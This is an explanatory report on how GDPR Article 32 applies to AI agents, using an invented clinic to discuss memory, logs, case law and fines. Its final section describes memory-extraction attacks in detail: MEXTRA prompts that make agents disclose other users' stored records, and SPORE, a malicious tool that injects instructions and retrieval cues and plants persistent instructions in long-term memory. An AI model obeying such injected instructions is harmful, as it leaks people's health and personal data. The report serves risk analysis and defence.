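# Security of AI agents under GDPR Article 32: memory extraction, hijacked actions and incident response

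## How an AI agent works and where it keeps personal data

An AI agent is a system in which a language model pursues a goal in several steps, using tools and memory. The model by itself only takes in and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to other software, such as a mailbox, a customer database or a store of notes from earlier sessions. Businesses already use agents to book travel, handle customer complaints and enter data, and much of this work involves personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. In the European Union, Article 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep such data secure. Agents make this harder because they copy personal data into places where an ordinary program would not, and act on text that strangers wrote.

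Regulators describe agents in similar terms. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes an agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal, splitting a complex task into subtasks and carrying them out with different tools. The British regulator, the ICO, describes an agent as a language model connected to tools, databases and memory. This description comes from a foresight report that the ICO does not offer as guidance. The report excludes chatbots with no connection to external tools, even if their sellers call them agents.

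In an invented example, a private clinic uses an AI agent to manage appointments. The agent reads the clinic's incoming email and holds a record for each of 200 patients in long-term memory. It can use the clinic's calendar and email account, as well as an insurance-check tool that an outside supplier runs. One Monday, a patient emails to say that she would like to move her cardiology appointment to Thursday, that she has changed insurer, and that her mother, who has dementia, will be coming with her.

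### The agent loop

*Isolated but Exposed* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent's work as a loop of four stages: retrieve, plan, act and write. At the clinic, the arrival of the email starts the loop.

Retrieval comes first. The agent's software converts the email into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It compares this list with the embedding of every record in long-term memory and fetches the closest ones. If x is the current input, d a stored record and e(·) the conversion into an embedding, then

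retrieved records = the k records d with the smallest distance between e(x) and e(d)

where k is a number that the developers fix in advance. Nothing in this rule refers to who sent the email. If k is five, the clinic's agent fetches five records, and at least four of them belong to other patients. Developers can add a filter, and many commercial products tie each memory to one user's identifier. At the clinic that identifier would not help much, since the user is the clinic itself and a single memory holds all its patients.

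Next the model plans. The software assembles one long text and passes it to the model. In Gao and colleagues' layout, this text contains the standing instructions, a description of each available tool, the records from long-term memory, the steps so far in the session and the newest input. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to another program with the details filled in.

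When the model produces a call to the insurance check, the software sends the supplier the patient's name, date of birth and new policy number. It may also send other data, such as the patient's diagnosis, because the model fills in the request from everything in its context. Gao and colleagues describe a very similar case, in which a request for a medical appointment can carry health conditions from memory to an outside healthcare service without the patient's explicit consent.

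The supplier's answer becomes the new input and the loop repeats, including retrieval, so the wording of the answer now influences which patient records the software fetches. On later rounds the agent looks up Thursday in the calendar, moves the appointment and writes to the patient. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the agent reaches its limit on tool calls, which common agent frameworks set at 5 to 20 per request.

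On every round the software also writes the exchange to memory. The session record grows by one entry, while long-term storage involves more processing. Du (2026) explains in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* that a well-designed system summarises entries, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes entries. Fixed rules may determine what it keeps, or the model may choose by calling memory functions as it would call any other tool. Either way, stored entries shape later actions, and those actions produce further entries. Du notes that one bad entry can affect the store for many steps afterwards.

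### What the memory holds

Short-term memory is what the agent holds in the model's input during one session. At the clinic it contains the patient's email, the five records the software fetched, the supplier's answer and the draft reply. It disappears when a new session begins, but until then it can contain data about people unconnected to the request.

Long-term memory keeps information across sessions. The literature borrows its subdivisions from psychology:

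- Semantic memory holds facts. At the clinic these might be a patient's allergy, her insurer and her preference for morning appointments. The AEPD points out that such facts can add up to a continuously updated profile of a person.
- Episodic memory holds events, for example that the agent moved a named patient's scan in March after her insurer refused to pay. Agents use past episodes as models for handling similar cases, which gives developers a reason to keep them.
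- Procedural memory holds ways of doing things, such as asking for a referral letter before booking a scan. It looks impersonal. But some agents rewrite their own instructions in the light of experience, and a rule that grew out of one patient's complaint may still carry her name.

The boundaries are loose. Du describes how several episodes can condense into a fact. For example, if a user corrects the date format three times, the agent can store a lasting preference. This is harmless for a date format but may not be for health information. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) examined 7,051 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and found that some passing questions about symptoms had been stored as ongoing conditions, such as a "persistent dry cough". For a clinic, this is a problem of accuracy as well as confidentiality.

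Zaman and Hoque classed 41% of the entries as containing health disclosures, but their definition was broad. In 62% of the health-related entries, the main disclosure was a detail such as age, gender or occupation that gave context to a health question, and only 3.6% of all entries reached their high or extreme risk levels. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the GDPR's own definitions in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. Among 2,050 entries from 80 ChatGPT users, 28% contained personal data and 7% contained special-category data, the GDPR's term for particularly sensitive information such as health, religion or sexual orientation. More than half of the participants had at least one special-category entry, although OpenAI's documentation said that the system would not store such information unless the user asked. Both studies used a language model to label the entries. In the study by Dash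 and colleagues, the model agreed with human annotators about 74% of the time, so the percentages are rough.

Users had explicitly asked for about 4% of the entries in one study and under 5% in the other; the system had created the rest without an explicit request. Both teams identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed some that users phrased differently, but hardly enough to change the overall finding.

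Users cannot easily check what an AI product has kept about them. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) had two invented personas with 83 personal attributes converse with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika. They then compared the memory page that each product shows its users with its answers to direct questions about each attribute. After ordinary conversations with no cue to remember, the questions revealed on average 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page displayed. Gemini and Copilot displayed none. After the researchers deleted everything, direct questions to ChatGPT still had a leakage rate of 26.7%. Gemini's rate was zero on the same test, but it leaked a little on others, and all five products leaked on at least one test. Two personas are a small basis for ranking products, but the results show that a product can retain personal data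 even when its memory page is empty.

All these measurements come from consumer assistants. A clinic that builds its own agent can set stricter rules about what to store and inspect the database directly, but it has to choose to do so. The AEPD describes arrangements ranging from a single repository that holds everything, from which the agent picks what it needs, to a store divided by purpose, case and user. The clinic's 200 records in one memory are close to the single repository.

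The mother in Monday's email has never used the clinic's agent and may not know that it exists, but its long-term memory may now include the fact that she has dementia, probably under her daughter's name. Agents with access to mailboxes, meeting notes and shared files collect a lot of information about people who have never used them. The mother has the same rights of access and erasure as any patient, but the clinic could have trouble finding her data if she exercised them.

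### Logs

Logs are records of what the agent, its model and its tools did, kept for supervision and investigation. According to *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), developers typically log every model call, every tool call, every memory read and write, and every branch in the agent's decisions. If the log of a model call includes the input, it contains all the text the software put together for that step, including the patient's email, the mention of her mother's dementia and the four other patients' records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents a collection of such logs for research into agent failures, warns that users' instructions, intermediate reasoning and the details of tool calls may all expose private information. The collection avoids real users' data for that reason.

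The AEPD calls logs a "shadow memory". Deleting a patient's record from long-term memory leaves the copies in the logs. If the clinic also used the same model for billing and staff scheduling, the model's logs would combine data from all three activities, and if an outside company runs the model, that company may hold the logs. But after an incident, the clinic would need logs to reconstruct what the agent had done, so the AEPD treats them as both a protective measure and a source of risk.

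### What changes compared with a chatbot

With a simple chatbot, an organisation could concentrate its privacy controls on the final answer and filter what the model was about to say. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, argue that agents remove this single checkpoint. Personal data can leave in a database query, in the details of a tool call or in a message to another agent, and the final answer may show no trace of it. Data that the agent stores in one session can also surface in another, in front of a different person. (The line between the two kinds of system has blurred, since popular chatbots now have memory and tools of their own.)

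Agents also hold credentials. The clinic's agent needs the password or access token for the email account, which gives it access to every message in the account, including those unrelated to appointments. Some agents operate the user's screen and cursor, which lets them do whatever that user can do. A person may notice a chatbot's bad answer before acting on it, but an agent may have already acted on its mistake, for example by sending an email.

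The remaining difference is that the model receives the clinic's instructions, the patients' records and a stranger's email as a single text, and it cannot reliably distinguish the instructions it should follow from the content it should only process. Attackers exploit this through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content that the agent reads. The table shows where such content can enter the clinic's system and where personal data can leave it.

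| Part of the system | Where an attacker can enter | Where data can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows the address can put text before the model | |
| Outgoing email | | A reply can contain other patients' data or go to the wrong address |
| Insurance-check tool | The supplier, or someone who has broken into its systems, controls the answer | The details of each request go to the supplier |
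| Calendar | An outside invitation can carry text in its title or notes | Outside guests can read what the agent writes in a shared entry |
| Long-term memory | Text from an email can enter the store and return in later sessions | Retrieval copies patients' records into the model's input |
| Language model, if another company runs it | | The whole input goes to that company at every step |
| Logs | | Anyone with access can read copies of all of the above |

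A proof-of-concept test showed that personal data can leave an agent through outgoing email. Jarin and colleagues had Gemini send emails to a third party, and 59 of the 83 attributes reached the recipient at least once. The conversations behind those emails had not supplied these attributes, which came from memory.

### Who answers for the data

The GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), assigns duties by role. A controller is the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, and a processor is an organisation that processes it on the controller's behalf. A supervisory authority is an independent public body that monitors and enforces the regulation. Article 51 requires every member state to have at least one, such as the AEPD in Spain or the DPC in Ireland (European Union, 2016). A personal data breach is a security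 failure that leads to personal data being lost, altered, or disclosed or accessed without authorisation. The EU is negotiating amendments to the GDPR, and the member states' position of October 2026 would keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

The clinic remains a controller when it uses an agent. If it rents the agent as a service, the provider is normally its processor. The insurance-check supplier is harder to classify. A supplier that only looks up policies on the clinic's instructions would also be a processor, but the AEPD gives the example of a health facility whose agent sends treatment data to an insurer to settle the costs, and it regards both organisations as controllers. The clinic has to work out these roles for every service its agent can reach, preferably before the agent uses it. If the agent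 emails one patient's diagnosis to another patient, the clinic has a personal data breach, whether an attacker planted the instruction or the software fetched the wrong record.

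## What Article 32 of the GDPR requires

Article 32 requires security that suits the risk, so a personal data breach at the clinic would not necessarily mean that the clinic had violated the article. The legal outcome would depend on how likely and how serious the breach was, and on what the clinic had done to prevent it.

### The text of the article

Article 32(1) of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* requires both controllers and processors to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to reach a level of security appropriate to the risk. Access controls are a technical measure, and a rule about which staff may change the agent's settings is an organisational one. The relevant risk is to people's rights and freedoms, so a clinic cannot treat a leak as minor just because it would cost the clinic little.

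To decide what is appropriate, an organisation has to weigh these factors:

- The state of the art, meaning roughly the protective measures that are available and effective at the time. The GDPR does not define the term.
- The costs of implementation, which include staff time as well as money.
- The nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. The clinic's agent handles health data about 200 patients and some of their relatives. Its purpose is to book appointments, which takes much less information than treating patients.
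- The likelihood and severity of the risk to people.

Article 32(1) then lists four measures. An organisation must take each one only "as appropriate", and it may also need measures that are not on the list. The table shows what the four would involve for the clinic's agent.

| Measure in Article 32(1) | What it involves for the clinic's agent |
|---|---|
| (a) Pseudonymisation and encryption | The clinic could store codes in place of patients' names and have ordinary software put the names back when an email goes out. Encryption protects the records from someone who steals the disk. It does not protect them from someone who manipulates the agent, because the agent reads them in decrypted form. |
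| (b) Ongoing confidentiality, integrity, availability and resilience of systems | Integrity means that the data stay correct. A false entry in long-term memory is a security problem even if nobody outside the clinic ever sees it. |
| (c) The ability to restore availability and access to data promptly after an incident | The clinic needs backups of the memory and the calendar. If someone has planted a false entry, it also needs to know when, so that it can restore a copy from before that date. |
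| (d) Regular testing of whether the measures work | The clinic should repeat its tests when the model, its instructions or its tools change, since the earlier results may no longer hold. |

Article 32(2) requires an organisation to consider, in particular, the risks of destruction, loss, alteration, and unauthorised disclosure of personal data or access to them, whether accidental or unlawful. The clinic must therefore plan for software that fetches the wrong record as well as for attackers. Article 32(2) covers data that an organisation transmits, stores or otherwise processes. For an agent, this includes data in tool calls, long-term memory and the text that the software assembles for the model.

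Article 32(3) lets an organisation use an approved code of conduct or certification as part of its evidence that it complies. But under Article 42, certification is voluntary, lasts at most three years and does not reduce the organisation's responsibility. Article 32(4) covers people who act under the organisation's authority and fits AI agents poorly, as explained below.

### The test that courts apply

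The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law for national courts, which then decide the cases. A case note, *A Closer Look at the GDPR’s Security Requirements* (2024), describes the CJEU's *VB v Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), case C-340/21, as the first judgment to deal specifically with the GDPR's security requirements. The case arose from a cyberattack on Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency. In July 2019 the media revealed that personal data from the agency's system were on the internet. The attack affected more than 6 million people, and several hundred of them sued. One claimant, VB, asked for 1,000 leva (about €510) because she feared someone might misuse her data, or even blackmail or kidnap her. A court in Sofia dismissed her claim, in part because she had not proved that the agency had failed to take security measures.

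On appeal, Bulgaria's Supreme Administrative Court asked the CJEU whether the breach was enough to show that the agency's measures were inadequate. The CJEU answered that it was not, because Article 32 sets up a system for managing the risk of breaches, not for eliminating it. Controllers must also be able to demonstrate that their measures comply, which would be pointless if every breach automatically proved that they didn't.

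However, the CJEU held that the controller must prove that its measures were appropriate, so VB did not have to show what was wrong with the agency's security. If this burden fell on the people whose data had leaked, their right to compensation would lose much of its effect. Although the ruling concerned a claim for damages, the CJEU based it on the controller's general duty to demonstrate compliance, so the clinic should expect a supervisory authority to ask for the same proof.

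The test has two stages:

1. Identify the risks of a breach that the processing creates and the possible consequences for people, taking into account how likely and how severe they are.
2. Determine whether the measures were appropriate to those risks, given the state of the art, the costs, and the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing.

Controllers have some discretion in choosing their measures, but a national court must examine what those measures consisted of, how the controller applied them and what effect they had in practice. A security policy that nobody followed would not be enough. An expert's report may help, but national courts cannot treat one as always necessary or as sufficient on its own.

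The Bulgarian agency had also argued that it could not be liable for a crime that outsiders committed. The court answered that a controller may have to compensate people even after an attack by cybercriminals, unless it proves that it is in no way responsible for the damage (CJEU press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21*, 2023).

A month later, the CJEU applied the same reasoning to an employee's mistake in *MediaMarktSaturn* (2024), case C-687/21. Staff at the German electronics retailer Saturn gave a customer's appliance and signed contract to another customer who had jumped the queue. The contract contained the first customer's address, employer, income and bank details. Saturn recovered the papers within half an hour. The CJEU held that such a mistake can indicate that the controller's measures were inadequate, for example because it had not properly considered the risks.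 But the mistake alone is not enough to prove this, and the national court must consider all the evidence that the controller offers in its defence.

This case resembles what could happen at the clinic, where the agent might attach one patient's record to a reply meant for another. The clinic could defend itself in court, but it would need evidence.

### Applying the test to the clinic

At the first stage, the clinic faces a risk of high severity because the memory contains health data and an email cannot be recalled once someone has read it. The likelihood is also high because the agent is open to indirect prompt injection by email, and because retrieval brings other patients' records into the model's input even without an attacker.

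The CJEU's later *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025) concerned Russmedia, which runs an online marketplace in Romania. An unidentified user had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. The CJEU held that the operator of such a marketplace must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and verify that the advertiser is the person concerned or has that person's explicit consent. In most other cases it must refuse to publish. It must also take security measures against copying. The ruling does not apply directly to a clinic's mailbox, which is not a public marketplace, but it suggests that a court would give the clinic limited credit for reacting quickly after an agent had sent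 out health data that the clinic could have checked first.

At the second stage, the clinic has to justify each design choice that makes the agent riskier than the alternatives, preferably with reasons it wrote down before anything went wrong.

| Design choice | Risk | What the clinic should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| One memory for all 200 patients | One patient's email brings other patients' records into the model's input | Why it did not separate the records, or how well its filter worked in tests |
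| Sending replies without review | A wrong or manipulated email leaves before anyone sees it | Which types of message go out unreviewed, and how often the agent got them wrong in tests |
| Access to the whole mailbox | The agent can read and forward messages unrelated to appointments | Why a separate mailbox for appointments would not do |
| Letting the model write the insurance request freely | A diagnosis can reach the supplier | Which details the supplier needs, and what stops the others from being included |
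| Keeping the model's complete inputs in the logs | Copies of health data accumulate | Who can read the logs, how long the clinic keeps them, and why an investigation would need the full text |

The clinic may take cost into account, but cost justifies omitting some measures more easily than others. Restricting the insurance request to a name, a date of birth and a policy number costs little, so the clinic would struggle to explain why it had not done so. Reviewing outgoing email takes staff time. If the agent drafts 40 replies a day and a receptionist needs 30 seconds to check each one, the review takes 20 minutes a day, which is hard to call disproportionate for health data. A hospital that sends 10,000 replies a day would need more than 80 hours of staff time each day to check them all, and could more plausibly argue for reviewing only the replies that contain medical details.

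In *From Rights to Runtime*, an opinion piece for developers, Navaie similarly proposes safeguards that increase with the stakes. A read-only agent with no lasting memory gets basic controls. If an agent can make changes, software blocks all outgoing requests except those a rule expressly permits. Actions that would seriously affect someone need a person's approval first. Navaie acknowledges that these controls slow the agent down and add costs for computing, storage and reviewers. The proposal has no legal force, but a clinic that sorted its agent's actions this way would have a record of how it matched its measures to its risks.

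The GDPR already provides a place for such a record, the data protection impact assessment. Article 35 requires an organisation to analyse the risks and planned countermeasures in writing before it starts processing that is likely to create a high risk for people. Navaie refers developers to the European regulators' guidelines, which list nine criteria for recognising high risk. Meeting two is usually enough to require an assessment. The clinic appears to meet at least three, because it processes sensitive data, its patients count as vulnerable under the guidelines, and it uses a new technology to process the data.

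The clinic also depends on evidence from its suppliers. When a processor runs the agent or the model, Article 28 requires a contract that binds the processor to the clinic's documented instructions and to the security measures under Article 32. The contract must also cover subcontractors and the return or deletion of the data when the service ends. For an agent, the clinic would also want the contract to provide for the results of the processor's security tests and notice before the processor replaces the model. Otherwise, the clinic would have to prove the security of a system that it could not inspect and that might have changed since its last assessment.

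### Software that takes instructions from strangers

Article 32(4) requires controllers and processors to take steps to ensure that any "natural person" who acts under their authority and has access to personal data processes them only on the controller's instructions, unless the law requires otherwise. A natural person is a human being, such as the clinic's receptionist or a supplier's engineer who can read the logs. The term does not include the agent, although the agent does part of the receptionist's job and may follow instructions from anyone who emails it.

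Read literally, Article 32(4) therefore does not apply to the agent. One can reasonably argue that this leaves no gap in the law, because software is a means by which the clinic processes data, and Article 32(1) already requires the clinic to secure it. If the agent sends out a patient's record because it followed instructions in an email, that is an unauthorised disclosure of the kind listed in Article 32(2), whatever the agent's legal status.

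The opposing argument is that Article 32(4) sets a specific goal that the general duty lacks, namely that those who handle the data act only on the controller's instructions. Article 32(1) only sets a standard that the clinic may weigh against cost and the state of the art, so a clinic could argue that no available measure reliably keeps an agent to its instructions and that it had done what it could. The difference is limited, because Article 32(4) itself only requires "steps". But it would be odd if an organisation could escape a rule about following instructions by replacing an employee with software that is easier to mislead.

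In *juris* (2024), case C-741/21, the CJEU interpreted this paragraph as it applies to human staff. The German company juris had kept sending advertising to a man who had objected to it, and suggested in its defence that an employee had failed to follow instructions. The CJEU held that a controller must ensure that its employees apply its instructions correctly, and cannot avoid liability by showing that someone disobeyed them. To escape liability, the controller must prove that no failure in its own data protection duties caused the damage.

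The same logic would probably apply with more force to an agent. Suppose the clinic's standing instructions forbid the model to disclose one patient's data to another, but an attacker's email gets it to do so anyway. If the clinic relied only on those instructions, it would be making much the same defence that failed in *juris*, and about a system it had chosen and configured itself. An employer can use training and discipline to keep staff to their instructions, but these have no direct equivalent for an agent, so the clinic would need technical limits on what the agent can read and send.

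An attack by email also combines the situations in the Bulgarian and German cases. An outsider supplies the instruction, as in the Bulgarian cyberattack, but the clinic's own system discloses the data, as the staff did at Saturn in Germany. The clinic bears the burden of proof under either comparison. The comparison with Saturn is worse for the clinic, because the CJEU accepted there that a mistake on the controller's own side can indicate inadequate measures.

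None of these judgments involved an AI agent, and other EU documents offer little guidance on agents. In *Security, privacy, and agentic AI in a regulatory view*, Zhang and Maharjan (2026) reviewed 24 EU documents on AI from 2024 and 2025, including the AI Act, and found no formal mention of agentic AI before October 2025. Most of the documents discussed privacy and security in general terms, with few provisions for specific kinds of AI system. For now, the security required for agents depends mostly on how authorities and courts interpret the general wording of Article 32.

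### A standard that changes within months

The state of the art can work in a controller's favour. The law firm Littler's *Missing security measures triggered GDPR fine* describes a Danish High Court case about a regional authority that had put a 2011 presentation on its website. A chart in the presentation gave access to the personal identification numbers behind it. The court acquitted the region on this count because the region had organisational measures and no technical tool at the time could effectively find such embedded data. On another count, the court found that the region had violated Article 32.

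For most office software, protections change slowly enough for an annual review to be sufficient. Attacks on agents, and the defences against them, can change within months. A filter that stopped every attack in the clinic's spring tests may fail by autumn because someone has published a new technique. A safer design that was a research prototype when the clinic bought its agent may since have become a standard option. The clinic would then have to explain why it had not adopted that design, or at least show that it had considered doing so.

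Evidence of security therefore goes out of date quickly. In the Bulgarian case the CJEU noted that a recent review of a controller's security by an independent authority could make an expert's report unnecessary. The review had to be recent because the GDPR requires controllers to review and update their measures where necessary. A test report on last year's model would be weak evidence about this year's. It makes more sense for the clinic to review its security after events such as a new model, a new tool or a newly published attack than to do so only on fixed dates.

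If no available measure makes an agent safe enough for the data it handles, the better reading of the GDPR is that the clinic should not run it in that form, because security must still be appropriate to the risk. Article 36 requires a controller to consult the supervisory authority before it starts processing if its impact assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. This requirement would make little sense if using the best available protection were always enough. The Danish acquittal gives some support to the other reading, that the state of the art limits what the law can demand and a clinic using the best available protection has complied. Unlike the Danish region, the clinic can also give the agent less access. If the part of the system that reads emails cannot reach the other patients' records, the clinic does not need a perfect defence against malicious emails.

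### Fines and compensation

A security failure can infringe two provisions with different maximum fines. Article 32 sets out the security duty in detail. Article 5(1)(f) makes appropriate security one of the basic principles of the GDPR, under the name "integrity and confidentiality". In Article 83, the European Union set these ceilings:

| Infringement | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Article 32 | €10 million or, for an undertaking, 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
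| Article 5(1)(f) | €20 million or, for an undertaking, 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

For a clinic with a turnover of €3 million, the percentages come to €60,000 and €120,000, so the fixed amounts are the ceilings. For a software supplier with a turnover of €2 billion, the percentages set the ceilings, at €40 million and €80 million. If an organisation infringes both provisions through the same or linked processing, the total fine cannot exceed the maximum for the more serious infringement.

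Fines can be far below these limits because they must be proportionate. Authorities consider the number of people affected, the types of data, any negligence and what the organisation did to reduce the harm. They also consider the measures it had adopted under Article 32, so the clinic's written justifications could reduce a fine even if they did not prevent one. Articles 33 and 34 impose separate duties to report breaches, and violating those duties falls under the lower limit.

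Compensation, by contrast, is meant to make good the damage rather than to punish, so the CJEU has held that the seriousness of the infringement does not affect the amount. A claimant must show an infringement, actual damage and a causal link between them, but the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. Fear that personal data will be misused can count as damage, though according to the case note on the Bulgarian judgment the fear must be well founded and specific. If the clinic and its processor are both responsible for the same damage, a patient can recover the whole amount from either, and whichever pays can reclaim the other's share.

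The UK retained the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU. Article 32 in the UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* has the same factors, four measures and reference to natural persons, with small changes to the wording on certification and legal obligations. CJEU judgments made after 2020 do not bind UK courts, which may still take them into account.

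## Extracting personal data from an agent's memory

The level of security Article 32 requires of the clinic depends partly on how easily someone could extract patients' data from its agent. Memory extraction means getting an agent to disclose personal data in its memory to someone not entitled to it. An attacker can do this without breaking into the database, because the agent's software already copies stored records into the model's input at every step. The attacker only needs to influence which records it copies and where the model's output goes.

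### How the input selects the records

The usual selection method, top-k retrieval, fetches the k records whose embeddings are closest to that of the current input. The memory changes slowly, so from one step to the next the result depends mostly on the input. Whoever writes the input, whether a patient or the supplier of a tool, therefore influences which records the software retrieves. For example, an email about chemotherapy brings up the records of cancer patients, whoever sent it.

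Some agents instead use edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another, so length and phrasing matter more than topic.

Researchers measure the damage with the record extraction rate:

record extraction rate = distinct records leaked / records stored

Only distinct records count, because the same record often comes up many times. Suppose that the clinic's agent fetches four of its 200 records for each email, and an attacker sends 30 emails. If no record ever came up twice, the attacker could reach 30 × 4 = 120 records, a rate of 60%. If each email fetched four records at random, any given record would have a 98% chance of staying out of one email's results and a 0.98^30 chance of staying out of all 30. The expected number of distinct records would be

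200 × (1 − 0.98^30) ≈ 91

or about 45% of the memory. Thirty versions of the same message would reach fewer, since similar emails fetch similar records. An attacker who chose a different medical topic each time might reach more. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a comparison of attacks on systems that answer questions from a document store, also found that more varied queries improve extraction. All these figures assume that the model discloses everything the software fetches.

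### Querying a shared memory

*Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how much an ordinary user could extract from a memory that also held other users' records. In the attack, called MEXTRA, the attacker could send messages to the agent and see the results, but had no access to its code or database.

The two agents attacked both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about electronic health records, and RAP shops on a simulated website. Each agent had 200 records in memory, each pairing a past user's request with the agent's solution. The requests to EHRAgent could reveal a patient's number, medication or hospital stay.

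Each attack message had two parts. The first singled out the past requests as the text to disclose, because the model's input also contained long descriptions of databases and functions. The second specified an output format that suited the agent's normal work. For example, the shopping agent can type text into the website's search box, where the attacker can read it, but it does not write replies. A language model wrote 30 variations of the message, and the researchers tried each one up to three times.

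The attack recovered 50 records from EHRAgent and 26 from RAP, or 25% and 13% of the records stored. The models rarely limited the extraction, since 83% of the messages to EHRAgent and 87% of those to RAP extracted every past request that the software had fetched. A greater limit was that the software often fetched the same records again. EHRAgent fetched four records per message, as in the clinic example, but the 30 messages reached only 55 distinct records, compared with the 91 expected from random retrieval. RAP fetched three per message and reached 27, compared with about 73 expected from random retrieval.

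An attacker can reduce this repetition. When the researchers mentioned a different type of product in each message to RAP, 50 messages fetched 84 distinct records instead of 35, although the agent disclosed a smaller share of them. The table shows how other choices changed the number of records recovered with 30 messages.

| What the researchers varied | Agent | Records recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Edit distance or embeddings | EHRAgent | 50 with edit distance, 20 with embeddings |
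| Edit distance or embeddings | RAP | 46 with edit distance, 26 with embeddings |
| Number of records in memory | EHRAgent | 31 of 50, 50 of 200, 59 of 500 |
| Language model | RAP | 23 with GPT-4, 26 with GPT-4o, 17 with Llama3-70b |
| Leaving out the part of the message about the form of output | EHRAgent | 36 instead of 50 |
| Leaving out the part of the message about the form of output | RAP | 6 instead of 26 |

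Fetching more records at a time also increased the leak. Llama3-70b's lower figure is not evidence of better security, because the model completed only 8% of its ordinary shopping tasks.

Attackers extract more records from a larger memory, but a smaller share of them. Wang and colleagues, who conclude that a larger memory is riskier, report losses of 62% from a 50-record memory and 12% from a 500-record one. If the clinic deleted three quarters of its 200 records, these results suggest that an attacker would recover 31 records instead of 50. Fewer patients would suffer a breach, but each patient still in the memory would face a higher risk.

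The percentages may not hold for a current agent, since GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models may refuse more of these requests. But the setting is close to the clinic's, where patients share one memory, anyone who knows the address can message the agent, and the reply goes back to the sender.

Attackers can also query data outside the agent's memory. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks on the documents or databases behind a tool, such as the clinic's calendar. These attacks are less predictable, because the attacker's message reaches the data only if the model calls the right tool with a suitable request.

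### Memory isolation

A shared memory can leak without any attack. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent that serves a research group and saves one scientist's preferred experimental methods to shared memory. When a colleague later asks what the group is working on, the agent's summary reveals the scientist's unpublished research.

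The standard answer to both problems is memory isolation, which means keeping each user's stored records out of reach of every other user's requests. Retrieval then depends on the user u as well as the input:

R(x, u) = the k records d belonging to u with the smallest distance between e(x) and e(d)

Ordinary software applies this filter before the model receives anything, so no wording in x can remove it. A user who tried MEXTRA would recover only their own records.

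Gao and colleagues reviewed how three providers separate each user's memories from those of others. ChatGPT and Claude tie each memory to the user's account. Mem0, a memory service that developers can build into their own agents, labels every memory with identifiers for the user, agent, session and application. It keeps all users' memories in the same physical storage and filters them by label, so a developer who passes the wrong identifier could expose another user's data.

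Since the agent's only user is the clinic, the clinic would have to isolate records by patient. The software would need to work out which patient an email concerns before retrieving anything. The sender's address is weak evidence, since people can forge addresses and a daughter may write on behalf of her mother. If the software could not match an email to a patient with enough confidence, it should retrieve no patient records and pass the email to a receptionist. The agent could still find a free appointment, because it only needs to know which times are taken.

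Isolation controls whose records the agent may fetch, but not who wrote the input or who receives the output. While the agent is handling one patient's request, the isolation filter correctly lets that patient's records through. If the input is a supplier's reply, the supplier influences which of those records the agent retrieves, and the agent's next tool call can send them to the supplier.

### Extraction through a tool

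Gao and colleagues built an attack on this weakness, called SPORE. The attacker is a developer who offers a useful tool, such as a weather service or an insurance check, through a marketplace. Once organisations have connected the tool to their agents, the developer changes what it returns. The attacker cannot see the agent's instructions, code or memory, but can open an ordinary account and practise on their own data. The attack works on agents that retrieve memories automatically at every step.

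In a simple version of the attack, each of the tool's answers would contain an instruction to send retrieved records back to the tool and a cue, such as "diabetes", to retrieve particular records. This works badly because the software converts the whole answer into a single embedding. The instruction is long and the same each time, so it largely determines the embedding. Answers with the cues "diabetes" and "finance" therefore have similar embeddings and retrieve many of the same records.

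SPORE delivers the instruction and the cues at different times. The tool's first answer contains only the instruction, which stays in short-term memory for the next few rounds. Later answers contain only cues. Each cue fetches the records closest to it, the model includes them in its next call to the tool, and the attacker uses them to choose the next cue. Some cues explore near records already found, while others target parts of the memory the attack has not reached.

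The choice of cues also matters a great deal. When the researchers gave older attacks the same separation, they found few new records after about 100 user requests. SPORE kept finding more and had recovered nearly twice as many by 200 requests.

The attacker must also wait for a trigger, which is Gao and colleagues' term for a user request that involves the tool. Each trigger allows only a few rounds before the agent reaches its limit on tool calls. SPORE can therefore leave an instruction in short-term or long-term memory to restart the extraction during later, unrelated requests. Leaving the instruction in long-term memory is a form of memory poisoning, which the next section covers.

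The researchers tested SPORE on agents they had built, with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the main model and 200 records in memory. One set of records came from conversations between patients and doctors, and the other from everyday conversations like those a personal assistant might store. The table gives the record extraction rates.

| Triggers | What the attack leaves in memory | Medical records | Everyday records |
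|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ("unlimited") | Nothing after the request ends | 80.0% | 57.5% |
| 20 | An instruction in short-term memory | 47.0% | 44.0% |
| 1 | An instruction in short-term memory | 14.0% | 5.0% |
| 1, followed by 200 ordinary requests | An instruction in long-term memory | 76.5% | 69.0% |

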